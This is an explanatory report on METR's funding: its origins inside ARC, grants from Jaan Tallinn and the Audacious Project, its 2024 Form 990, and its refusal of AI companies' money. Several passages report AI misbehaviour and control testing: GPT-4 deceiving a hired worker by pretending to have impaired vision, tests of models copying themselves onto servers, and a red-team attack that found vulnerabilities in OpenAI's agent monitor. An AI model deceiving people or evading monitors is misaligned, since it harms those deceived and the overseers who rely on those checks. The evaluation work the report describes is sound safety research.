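# How METR is funded: its donors, its tax returns and its refusal of AI companies' money

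## What is METR, and who paid for its team before it was independent?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and publishes what it finds about their dangers. It says its central question is whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help, are on track to lose control of them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, put it more loosely in episode 34 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), where she said the mission is to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening".

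The systems come from frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR works with these companies and also checks their claims. According to METR's *Updates*, between September and November 2026 it summarised its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report. In the same months it described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

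This work is expensive. Barnes told Filan that METR starts from a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen, then works out what an AI would have to do at each step and turns those activities into repeatable tasks. The most realistic tasks might take weeks and use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnes wrote that METR also has to hire and pay people who might otherwise work at the frontier companies.

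Those companies could easily afford to pay for the tests, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to judge it leniently, and readers of a favourable report cannot tell whether it did. On its *Why donate?* page, METR links the trustworthiness of its evaluations to support from "a wide range of independent donors". A fundraising page is weak evidence for that link, and donors can have interests of their own. An evaluator with one dominant donor depends on that donor's goodwill, much as a contractor depends on a client's. So it matters how much each donor gave, as well as which donors METR turned away.

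METR is a tax-exempt charity, so it pays no income tax on donations and has no owners who could take a profit. Each year, a US charity of its size files Form 990, a public return on which it reports its income, spending, assets and senior pay to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). METR's team had no return of its own for its first year and a half because it was inside another charity. The most specific public evidence for that period is what grantmakers published about their grants.

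Grant announcements and tax returns record different things. A grantmaker's recommendation is advice to a donor, who still has to pay. A commitment is a promise of money, which the donor may pay in instalments over several years. The roughly $71 million that METR announced in August 2026 consists of commitments. Revenue is the income a charity records in its accounts for a given year. Help in kind is support other than cash. For METR, this is mainly free use of AI companies' models, given as tokens, the units of text by which companies measure use.

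### A project inside the Alignment Research Center

METR's team developed within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a charity in Berkeley, California. When ARC advertised for researchers in early 2022, it had two research staff, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who were looking for ways to make future machine-learning systems act in line with human interests. They did almost all their work with pen and paper, proposing an algorithm and then searching for a plausible situation in which it would fail.

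Before this project, Barnes had worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, according to METR's staff profile, *Beth Barnes*. METR has since carried out pilot risk assessments with both companies. In July 2022 Barnes had a team of three or four contractors and interns and wanted three to ten more contractors, at $50 an hour for at least 20 hours a week (Barnes, 2022, *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*). They would play the outside world in a kind of text-based game, while a language model tried to earn money and copy itself. Ten contractors on the minimum hours would have cost $10,000 a week, or about half a million dollars a year. Barnes also expected to hire one to three people in the following months.

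The team, by then called ARC Evals, became widely known for testing OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. Barnes described the method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview in the magazine Asterisk. The testers thought about the easiest way an AI might take power and picked out the hardest steps. They then gave the model a concrete task, such as using a credit card to set up a server that runs a copy of the model. When it failed, they asked whether slightly better tools would have let it succeed, supplied those tools and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the internet at the time, so a person carried out its browsing commands.

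The team concluded that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude could manage the fairly basic steps towards what it called autonomous replication: surviving on a cloud server, obtaining money and making more copies. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on effective charities, retold the best-known episode, in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with impaired vision so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. ARC publicly described the two evaluations on March 17, 2023, according to METR's *Research* page. In its first public report on the method, ARC Evals called its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships and said it was exploring others.

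On December 4, 2023, under the heading "ARC Evals is now METR", METR announced that the team's incubation at ARC was ending and that it was becoming an independent nonprofit. Two months later, it described 2023 as its first full year of operation, although it had spent eleven months of that year as part of ARC. By that account, ARC's donors were METR's first donors. But ARC also had to pay for its theoretical research, so their gifts supported METR's team only to the extent that ARC spent them on the team.

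### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants

The largest sums in this period came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications from organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival, a changing group of independent assessors called recommenders judges them, and outside donors then provide the money. The chief donor is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer and investor who helped create Skype. Tallinn also funded the grant of roughly $2 million with which SFF started in 2019. He publishes a list of philanthropic priorities to guide the recommenders, who are free to depart from it.

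SFF works out the amounts using its "S-Process", short for "simulation process". Each recommender draws a marginal value function for every applicant, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. For a small team, a recommender might rate the first $500,000 very highly, because it pays the salaries, and give the fourth million almost no value. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders to set how far to defer to each one. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, while the recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the donor could also make some final changes to the amounts. A figure such as $3,247,000 therefore reflects several people's judgement of what an applicant could usefully spend, weighted by the donor's trust in each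 person.

SFF also offers matching pledges, which pay out only if the organisation raises funds from other donors. SFF may offer one on top of an ordinary recommendation or in place of it. Adding a pledge to the ordinary grant therefore overstates what the organisation is certain to receive. SFF attached no matching pledges to its grants to ARC, but some of its later recommendations for METR include one.

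### The grants to ARC

In its second round of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended that Tallinn give ARC $2,179,000 for general support. It was the largest grant of the round, more than twice the next one. Tallinn was the only donor. Six recommenders took part, and SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) names the three who agreed to be identified: Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant. Barnes was already recruiting by then, so some of this money may well have gone to evaluations. ARC could decide how to spend general support, and SFF gave no breakdown.

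The grant from the first round of 2023 is much easier to interpret. SFF recommended $3,247,000 from Tallinn for "Alignment Research Center (Evals Team)", with ARC as the charity receiving the money for the team. This too was the largest grant of its round, about a sixth of the roughly $20 million SFF recommended. The announcement was public by April 30, 2023, about six weeks after ARC's account of the GPT-4 tests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists three of the recommenders, of whom there were again six: Olle Häggström, Steve Omohundro and Daniel Kokotajlo. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, also donated in that round, but SFF lists only Tallinn as the source of the evaluations grant.

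Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and since renamed Coefficient Giving, made two grants to ARC in 2022, both for general support. It recommended $265,000 for the first. The second was $1,250,000 over two years, awarded in November 2022, according to *Alignment Research Center*, a grant page on the site of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. That page also mentions earlier support in March 2022, which must be the $265,000, since Open Philanthropy lists only these two grants to ARC. The grants total $1,515,000, but the second ran until late 2024, well after METR had left ARC.

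The descriptions of both Open Philanthropy grants refer to research into ways of aligning AI that developers could adopt today and that would still work on future systems, which fairly summarises ARC's theoretical programme. Neither description mentions evaluations. The March grant came four months before Barnes advertised for contractors. ARC was free to spend some of the November grant on Barnes's team, but it would be a mistake to count the whole $1,515,000 as early funding for METR.

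ARC also returned one other grant. Earlier in 2022 it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally, if not legally, belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the sum aside until it could responsibly return it. ARC called this an easy decision in its own case because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. In a 2024 update it reported that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. The grant is easy to confuse with Open Philanthropy's grant of November 2022, which was for the same amount and came in the month FTX collapsed. ARC did not name the supporters who were willing to replace the FTX money.

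Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (August 2023) lists a smaller grant of $220,000 specifically for the evaluations team, ARC Evals. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and chose the fund's grants, recommended it, citing the team's strong plan and promising early progress. Longview expected the money to go mostly on staff and possibly on computing. The fund pooled gifts from 598 donors, who had given a little over $750,000 in its first year.

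| When | Source | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | ARC as a whole |
| 2022, before November | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 | ARC as a whole, which later returned it, less expenses |
| Second SFF round of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $2,179,000 | ARC as a whole |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years | ARC as a whole |
| First SFF round of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $3,247,000 | ARC's evaluations team |
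| August 2023 | Longtermism Fund | $220,000 | ARC's evaluations team |

Without the FTX money, these grants add up to $7,161,000. Slightly less than half of that, $3,467,000, was earmarked for the evaluations team, and 94 percent of the team's share came from Tallinn. Any smaller gifts that no grantmaker announced would lower that percentage, as would any general support from Open Philanthropy that ARC passed on to the team. The team now points to its wide range of donors, but in the year it became independent, most of its earmarked money came from Tallinn.

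After the split, SFF treated the two organisations as separate applicants. In its 2024 round, it recommended that Tallinn give ARC $197,000, none of it for METR, which had a separate grant in the same round. The team still needed money when it left ARC. In July 2023, Giving What We Can had judged that the team could make good use of millions of dollars more over the following 18 months. The team was a separate charity for most of that period.

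## Who has funded METR since it became independent?

In October 2024, ten months after leaving ARC, METR announced funding from the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative based at TED. The initiative had raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the American policy research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for work at METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. That is about five times as much as the largest known grant to METR's team at ARC. On its donor list, METR calls the award its "first institutional-scale funding".

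### The Audacious Project and Canary

The Audacious Project, which began in April 2018, brings wealthy donors together to jointly fund charities' large plans. The donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation, Emerson Collective and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. The initiative backs a new set of projects each year. Canary was one of ten in 2024, along with Food4Education, the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and a team of Argentine forensic anthropologists.

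Several of these donors are better known for their work on health, education and poverty than for any interest in AI. METR did not say in its announcement which of them paid for Canary or how much of the $17 million each one gave.

The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets the aim that by 2027 any new AI system should be able to go through rigorous safety tests before its release. RAND concentrates on misuse, such as making biological weapons, and METR on what AI agents can do by themselves. The award is for Canary, whereas SFF's grants to METR are for general support. The restriction looks light in practice, because METR planned to spend the money on much the same work it was already doing, which was developing tests of AI agents' ability to act autonomously and helping companies and governments run them.

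The Audacious Project also says that METR and RAND keep their research free of political and commercial pressure, but it is not an independent judge of this because it chose to fund the project and is promoting it.

METR does not define "institutional-scale", but a comparison makes the meaning fairly clear. The $204,000 that SFF recommended for METR in its 2024 round would have paid ten contractors for about 20 weeks, at the rate and minimum hours Barnes advertised in 2022. If METR spread its $17 million evenly over the three years to the end of 2027, it would have more than $5 million a year.

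One reader of Barnes's fundraising post tentatively argued that the Audacious award weakened the case for giving to METR for supporters of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. The reader saw the award as some evidence that METR could raise money from donors outside the movement, who would otherwise have spent it less well by the movement's standards. Individual supporters might therefore do more good by giving to organisations with fewer funding options, though the reader still called METR a great choice. Barnes, however, wrote in the post that fundraising was still limiting recruitment to some degree, as AI companies offered researchers rapidly rising pay.

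### Jaan Tallinn's grants to METR

Tallinn, who had provided most of the money earmarked for the team inside ARC, remained a donor. Since the split, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended the following sums for METR, all from Tallinn.

| SFF round | Grant | Matching pledge | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $204,000 | none | $204,000 |
| 2025 | $120,000 | $428,000 | $548,000 |
| 2026 | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | $2,201,000 |
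| Total | $1,099,000 | $1,854,000 | $2,953,000 |

Even if METR collects every matched dollar, the three rounds total $294,000 less than the single grant of $3,247,000 that SFF recommended for the team in 2023. The team's share of SFF's funding also fell, from about a sixth of the 2023 round to at most 1.6 percent of the total SFF recommended in 2025 and about 3.5 percent of what SFF expected to distribute in the main round of 2026.

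The Audacious award is one possible reason for the drop, since an extra dollar usually does less good at an organisation that already has a large award from someone else. Another is that the recommenders preferred other applicants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a total of $548,000 for METR. Of this, $120,000 was a "speculation grant", which SFF awards to some applicants before a round is complete. The remaining $428,000 was a matching pledge, so METR gained no further unconditional money when the round ended.

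The recommenders also differed widely in how much they wanted to give. SFF had divided the twelve of them into three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. The three people on the Freedom track accounted for $265,000 of METR's total, the six on the Main track for $192,000 and the three on the Fairness track for $15,000. The other $76,000 came from a simulated recommender, which SFF built by averaging everyone's judgements.

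A matching pledge has a rate as well as a maximum, and SFF gives half, one and three times the outside donation as example rates. To collect the full $428,000, METR would have to raise $856,000 from other donors at the lowest of these rates, $428,000 at the middle one, or about $143,000 at the highest. Applicants could choose to take some or all of their money as a matching pledge. SFF's software then raised their evaluations to account for the outside money the pledge would attract, so the size of a pledge doesn't reliably show what the recommenders would have given as an ordinary grant.

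SFF introduced these pledges in 2025, partly to make the organisations it supports less dependent on its own donor. This suits METR, which wants many donors. METR received the largest pledge in the 2026 round. It was more than twice the second largest, which was $650,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

### Does Open Philanthropy fund METR?

It would be natural to assume that Open Philanthropy has funded METR. METR's profile of a former adviser, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes Open Philanthropy as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work to reduce AI risk. Open Philanthropy also supported ARC while METR's team was there, and it gives heavily to similar organisations. In October 2026, under its new name of Coefficient Giving, it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

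But METR does not name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving among its donors. It names several much less prominent foundations, and a charity that publicly thanks its donors would normally include one that was among the largest funders in its field.

Canary is probably one source of confusion about METR's funding. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces an Open Philanthropy grant record from September 2025 for $10 million over three years to RAND for its work on Canary. Someone who knows Canary as METR's project could easily mistake this for a grant to METR.

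Open Philanthropy's $10 million may have been its part of the original $38 million joint award, since the grant record describes Canary's aims in nearly the same words as the Audacious Project does. It may equally have been new money, added eleven months later. RAND's own account of the project, *Canary*, credits the Audacious Project, RAND's discretionary research funds and unnamed partners, which does not settle the matter. If the gift was part of the $38 million, it may have helped METR indirectly by leaving the group's other donors less of RAND's share to cover.

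SFF lists only Tallinn as the funder for METR in its 2026 round, although Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Open Philanthropy, joined him in funding the round. Moskovitz is a named source for roughly three-fifths of the grants listed, including some to organisations whose work is close to METR's. SFF recommended that he give $306,000 to Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, and $1,360,000 to Palisade Research.

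The belief is probably wrong, at least for direct grants since METR became independent. The main evidence is METR's own list, which is incomplete, so a small or undisclosed gift remains possible.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its Director of AI Strategy, was an unpaid adviser to METR but is no longer affiliated with it. METR discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This matters because METR has assessed both companies' models. But METR does not link these ties to its funding, and we would be guessing if we used them to explain why Open Philanthropy is missing from the list.

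### The rest of the donor list

METR names seven foundations as donors: the Sijbrandij Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and Expa.org. Pew and Packard are long-established American institutions that support many causes unrelated to AI. A donor outside the AI companies can still have ties to one. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, is a former chief executive of Google, and METR has assessed risks with Google DeepMind.

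The individual donors include people from Jane Street, a trading firm, as well as David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field and Steve Newman. Ralston used to run the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Field co-founded the design software company Figma. METR recommends that most donors give through the donation site every.org, which passes their gifts on in batches with no restrictions on their use.

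METR also receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and by Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that advises donors. These funds make METR less dependent on any one contributor, although a single organisation still decides whether each fund gives again. Pooling also makes it harder for outsiders to trace METR's money to individual donors.

Two public bodies also fund METR. One is the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's centre for testing advanced AI, which METR thanks in its list of supporters. METR also calls the institute a partner, and the Audacious Project reported in 2024 that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was using METR's open-source software.

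The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, pays METR under a technical assistance contract to help with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR describes the contract as "a small part of our income". Unlike an AI company, a regulator loses no revenue if a model does badly in METR's tests. METR also belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force, but it does not describe either as a source of funding.

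METR's list of supporters is varied, but it gives no amounts or dates, so readers cannot tell from it how much METR depends on any one donor. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes the date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, which lets readers work out how much it depends on Coefficient Giving.

The list also ends with "many others", so METR has supporters it does not name there. In February 2026, METR explained that its confidentiality policy covers information about its funding, its relationships with AI companies and its access to unreleased models. The policy sorts this information into six levels, ranging from public to available only to a small group inside METR. A name's absence from the list is therefore only moderate evidence that the person or foundation has given nothing. None of this shows that METR is hiding an important donor, since charities often have supporters who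 prefer to stay anonymous, and some information about METR's funding may well be at the public level.

### The commitments of 2026

On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. This is more than four times its share of the Audacious award and nearly twice what was originally raised for the whole of Canary. METR plans to spend the money on studying what AI systems can do autonomously and on tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. It also plans to evaluate the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents, assess risks and investigate incidents.

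Donors may not have paid all of the $71 million yet, but Tallinn's current role is small relative to that total. SFF's 2026 recommendation for METR, with the matching pledge paid in full, equals about 3 percent of it, whether or not METR counted the recommendation in that figure. If the new gifts qualify as outside donations under SFF's rules, METR should have little trouble collecting the pledge. The new money also makes METR less dependent on a second award from the Audacious Project, whose published plan for Canary runs only to 2027.

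## What does METR's Form 990 show?

METR's Form 990 gives amounts but not donors' names, which appear without amounts in METR's donor list. ProPublica is an American investigative newsroom that republishes charities' returns from IRS data. In late August 2026, its page *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* listed only one return, for calendar year 2024. The return covers the year METR announced the Audacious award but ends more than a year before METR raised its 2026 commitments.

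| METR in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $13,603,035 |
| Program service revenue | $0 |
| Investment income | $36,120 |
| Total revenue | $13,639,155 |
| Expenses | $8,234,524 |
| Surplus | $5,404,631 |
| Total assets at year end | $6,544,206 |
| Liabilities at year end | $1,139,575 |
| Net assets at year end | $5,404,631 |

Contributions made up 99.7 percent of METR's revenue. It reported no program service revenue, which is the fees a charity charges for its work.

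METR's surplus for the year equals its year-end net assets to the dollar. Net assets are what a charity owns minus what it owes, and they normally change each year by the amount of the surplus or loss, so METR almost certainly began the year with none. *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a profile on the charity-rating site GiveRadar, also gives 2024 as the founding year. METR announced its independence in December 2023, but its own accounts appear to start in January 2024.

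METR spent an average of about $686,000 a month in 2024, so its net assets would have covered roughly eight more months at that rate. This estimate is rough because net assets can include money that donors have promised but not yet paid, or have restricted to a particular purpose. The monthly average also probably understates METR's full running costs, because another organisation paid some of its staff for part of the year.

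### Staff pay and the transfer from ARC

METR spent $1,118,235 on pay for officers, directors and key employees, which ProPublica calls executive compensation, and $2,962,402 on other salaries and wages. Together these make up just under half of its expenses. The remaining $4.15 million had to cover everything else, such as benefits, contractors, computing and rent. METR paid nothing to professional fundraisers, and according to GiveRadar, 84 percent of its spending went on programmes.

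METR paid its largest salary, $243,560, to Maksym Taran, a member of the technical staff. Three colleagues earned more in total because a "related" organisation paid them too. Tao Lin, also on the technical staff, had the highest total, with $184,335 from METR and $84,127 from the related organisation. Barnes received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organisation. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require a charity to report what related organisations paid the people it lists. Broadly, a related organisation is one that controls the charity, is controlled by it or is under the same control. Six people at METR received such pay, totalling $457,601.

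The related organisation is almost certainly ARC, though ProPublica's summary does not name it. The organisation paid Kyle Scott, METR's secretary and treasurer, $94,127. Grantable, a database of grantmakers, lists exactly that figure for Scott's pay as ARC's treasurer and secretary in 2024. According to Lucido Data's profile of ARC, Scott, Barnes and Hjalmar Wijk, another of the six, were all on ARC's payroll in 2023. Schedule R of the full return, where charities name their related organisations, would show whether the organisation is ARC.

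For Barnes, Wijk, Lin and Chris Painter of the policy staff, the related pay was between 30 and 33 percent of their salary for the year. If their salaries were steady, that is about four months' pay, which suggests they moved to METR's payroll around April. METR's expenses would then exclude part of the team's 2024 costs. If nearly all of METR's own spending fell in the last nine months of the year, it spent about $915,000 a month, and its reserve would have lasted just under six months at that rate.

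ARC also gave METR a grant of $4,553,935 directly, with the stated purpose "program spin-off". It was the only grant ARC reported. Kindora's profile of ARC dates the grant to 2025, but the revenue and expenses in that profile match Grantable's figures for 2024, and Impala, another grants database, also dates the grant to 2024.

The transfer was a third of METR's revenue that year. Without it, METR's surplus would have been $850,696, or about five weeks' spending. Most of the reserve therefore came from ARC, METR's former host, which must have been passing on money it had received from others. ARC had already counted those gifts as revenue, so adding ARC's earlier revenue to METR's for 2024 would count some donations twice.

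### Has METR grown?

One return shows how large METR was in 2024 but not whether it was growing. ARC's returns provide a rough baseline, although they also cover ARC's theoretical research. The ARC figures in the table below come from Grantable, except those for 2022, which come from Intellispect (revenue and expenses) and Give Freely (assets).

| Charity and year | Revenue | Expenses | Total assets |
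|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | $323,598 |
| ARC, 2022 | about $4.5 million | about $1.4 million | $4,716,204 |
| ARC, 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $7,411,763 |
| ARC, 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183, including the grant to METR | $3,691,533 |
| METR, 2024 | $13,639,155 | $8,234,524 | $6,544,206 |

ARC's staff grew from 8 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, according to Intellispect and Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits. In its 2023 return, ARC described its evaluation project and reported hiring two people for its theory programme and hosting five visiting researchers. Neither database shows how ARC divided its spending between the theory programme and the evaluation project.

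METR alone spent 31 percent more in 2024 than all of ARC did in 2023. If ARC paid all the METR team's costs in 2023, as METR's empty opening balance suggests, the team's spending must have grown by at least that much. Some of the increase may be the cost of running a second charity.

Excluding ARC's transfer, METR's revenue in 2024 was $9,085,220, slightly less than ARC had raised for both programmes the year before.

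METR's return for 2025 will be a better test. It was due on May 15, 2026, but charities can get an automatic six-month extension, which would have moved the deadline to November 16. ARC's returns for 2022 and 2023 both reached the IRS on November 15, the last day allowed. If METR files as late as ARC did, it was not a sign of a problem that ProPublica had no 2025 return in August. Charities must make their returns available for public inspection, so readers can ask METR for a copy instead of waiting for a website to publish it.

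Some databases appear to label 2024 figures as 2025. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, for example, lists the 2024 revenue of $13.6 million and budget of $8.2 million as "in 2025".

### When a promise becomes revenue

The IRS says that under standard US accounting rules for nonprofits, a charity that receives a multi-year grant should report the grant's present value as revenue straight away, before all the cash arrives. Present value is what the future payments are worth today, which is slightly less than their face value.

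If a donor promised METR $9 million in three equal yearly payments, starting immediately, METR would record about $8.66 million in revenue in the first year and only about $340,000 over the next two, assuming a 4 percent discount rate. Its returns would make the first year look much better than the other two, even though it received $3 million in each. But a charity records a conditional promise only once it has met the conditions. A matching pledge from SFF, for instance, would normally become revenue as METR raised the outside donations.

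METR cannot have recorded its whole share of the Audacious award, roughly $17 million, in 2024, because its total revenue that year was less than that. Excluding ARC's transfer, contributions came to $9,049,100, so roughly half of the award, or more, must belong in later returns. The payments may have had conditions, or some donors may have finalized their pledges only after the year ended. METR may also have recorded gifts only when the cash came in, since the IRS accepts the standard rules for reporting contributions but does not require them.

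For the same reason, the $71 million in commitments from 2026 doesn't show that METR has grown fivefold since 2024, when its revenue was $13.6 million. The commitments would average just under $24 million a year if spread over three years, or about $14 million if spread over five, which is close to METR's 2024 revenue. If the promises are unconditional, METR could still report most of the $71 million as revenue for 2026, which would make that year's revenue look unusually high.

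### Could the return reveal money from AI companies?

METR's Form 990 could reveal fees from AI companies, because the form separates contributions from payments for services. The IRS defines a contribution as a payment, or the part of one, for which the payer does not get fair value in return. For example, if a government agency pays a clinic to vaccinate the public, the clinic reports a contribution, but if the agency pays for its own employees' vaccinations, the clinic reports program service revenue. If an AI company paid METR to test its model, the payment would be much more like the second case.

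METR reported no program service revenue for 2024, and ARC reported none for 2022 or 2023, when METR's team was part of ARC. This is good evidence that the team was not selling evaluations to AI companies in those years, although the figures are self-reported. The IRS can fine a charity for incorrect information but does not require an audit with Form 990, as it explains in *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. A figure above zero in a later return would not prove that an AI company had paid METR, because income from METR's contract with the European AI Office could also count as program service revenue if the office is the main beneficiary.

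Gifts are much harder to check. A donation from an AI company would be included in the $13.6 million in contributions. Charities report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B, but the public copy leaves out the donors' names. The return is therefore consistent with METR's statement that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but cannot confirm the statement.

Some of METR's donors can be identified from their own tax returns, because US charities must list the larger grants they make. Impala lists three grants to METR in 2024, from ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, gave $184,000, according to Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc*. Impala also gives $184,000 as the median of the three grants, so the community foundation's grant cannot have been larger. The three grants total less than $5 million,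 so more than $8.6 million came from donors that this method does not identify. Individuals and companies do not publish such lists of their gifts.

Even a named grantmaker may not be the original donor. Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charities.

Similar records add to the team's known early funding. Cause IQ lists a grant of $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge to ARC for "General Support of Arc Evals Team", more than half the size of Tallinn's 2023 grant to the team. Adding it to the grants that funders announced brings the total earmarked for the team to $5,313,000 and lowers Tallinn's share from 94 to 61 percent. His share would be higher if Founders Pledge was passing on some of his money. Cause IQ also lists $1.5 million in general support for ARC from Effective Ventures Foundation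 USA, a charity linked to the effective altruism movement. Some of that money may have reached the team.

METR's reported revenue probably excludes the value of any free tokens it uses. The IRS tells charities not to count donated services or the free use of materials, equipment or facilities as revenue. In its example, a hotel gives a disaster relief charity vouchers for free rooms, and the charity reports no revenue from them. If another organisation buys the vouchers and donates them, the charity does report their value. The instructions do not mention AI models, but a company that lets METR use its models for free is in much the same position as the hotel.

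## What does METR refuse from AI companies, and how independent does that make it?

METR turns down AI companies' money but accepts free use of their models, and much of its work depends on their cooperation. It has tightened its rules on money, so 2025 descriptions of its policy are out of date.

### How the rule on money changed

Barnes's fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum almost certainly dates from 2025. A reader there congratulated METR on winning the Audacious award "last year", and METR announced the award in October 2024.

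Barnes wrote in the post that METR had not so far accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. This did not rule out gifts or payment for other kinds of work. Barnes was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. Half is a high limit, since METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and in a similar year could have taken almost $6.8 million from people whose employers it was testing. Barnes did not say that any employee had donated.

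In an earlier version of its homepage, from 2025 or later, METR made a firmer statement about fees for evaluating models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI: "We do not accept compensation for this work."

METR's position is now broader. It says that it has accepted no funding of any kind from AI companies, and that it cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier AI company employees. Without the words "at the direction of", an employee could still recommend a gift from a donor-advised fund, because the fund would formally be the donor.

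METR has not published the date it adopted the ban, and its list of updates has no separate entry for it. The ban appears on METR's donation page and on its every.org page, *METR*. Both pages also mention METR's Frontier Risk Report, which came out on May 19, 2026, so their current wording dates from then or later. METR may have adopted the ban earlier, at any time after Barnes's post. It is therefore unclear whether the ban already applied while METR was raising its $71 million in commitments, between about February and August 2026.

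| What METR could receive | METR's position |
|---|---|
| Fees for evaluations | Refuses them |
| Gifts from AI companies | Has accepted none |
| Gifts from frontier AI companies' current employees | Refuses them now, but was open to them in 2025 |
| Free tokens | Accepts them |
| Access to unreleased models and internal information | Accepts it |
| Gifts from investors in AI companies | Has no rule in its funding statement, and has accepted some |
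| Gifts from companies' former employees | Has no rule in its funding statement |

Former employees may still own shares in the company they left, so they can have the same financial interest as current staff.

### Why METR refuses, and what it costs

METR says it relies on independent funding because this lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. A company that pays for tests can usually choose which tests to pay for. An evaluator that depended on those fees might therefore neglect questions companies would rather avoid, even if all its reports were honest.

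The revenue of Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, gives a sense of how much money METR may be giving up. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce can take money from AI developers and their employees, and promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from them. In 2025, 32 percent came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, and it had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

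At 38 percent in total, Transluce would have been within the ceiling Barnes described in 2025. If lab employees had supplied the same share of METR's revenue in 2024, on top of everything else it raised, they would have added about $8.4 million, slightly more than METR spent that year. But METR's ban avoids a problem that Transluce now has: almost a third of Transluce's income comes from the staff of one company it might have to criticise, and many of those donors probably own shares in that company.

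The refusal also makes it harder for METR to compete with the AI companies for researchers. METR's *Careers* page now advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", but AI companies also offer staff shares, which can be worth far more than a salary, and as a charity, METR has no shares to offer.

Money is probably less of a constraint since METR raised its 2026 commitments. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), an essay otherwise very critical of METR. Spread over three years, $71 million would be roughly $680,000 a year per employee, though METR also has to pay for computing and plans to take on more work.

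### Do free tokens count as funding?

Gyges argues that METR's finances are not independent of Anthropic's because tokens are the main product AI companies sell, which makes free tokens close to a gift of cash. Gyges estimates, without showing a calculation, that METR could resell its tokens for "many millions of dollars", but adds that it certainly would not. METR describes the free tokens only as "significant". For scale, $1 million worth of tokens would have equalled about 12 percent of METR's spending in 2024.

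Free tokens are hard to object to when METR uses them to test the company's own model, since METR's donors would otherwise have to pay the company being tested. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. Those tokens are an ordinary running cost, and a company that covers it is subsidising METR much as a donor would.

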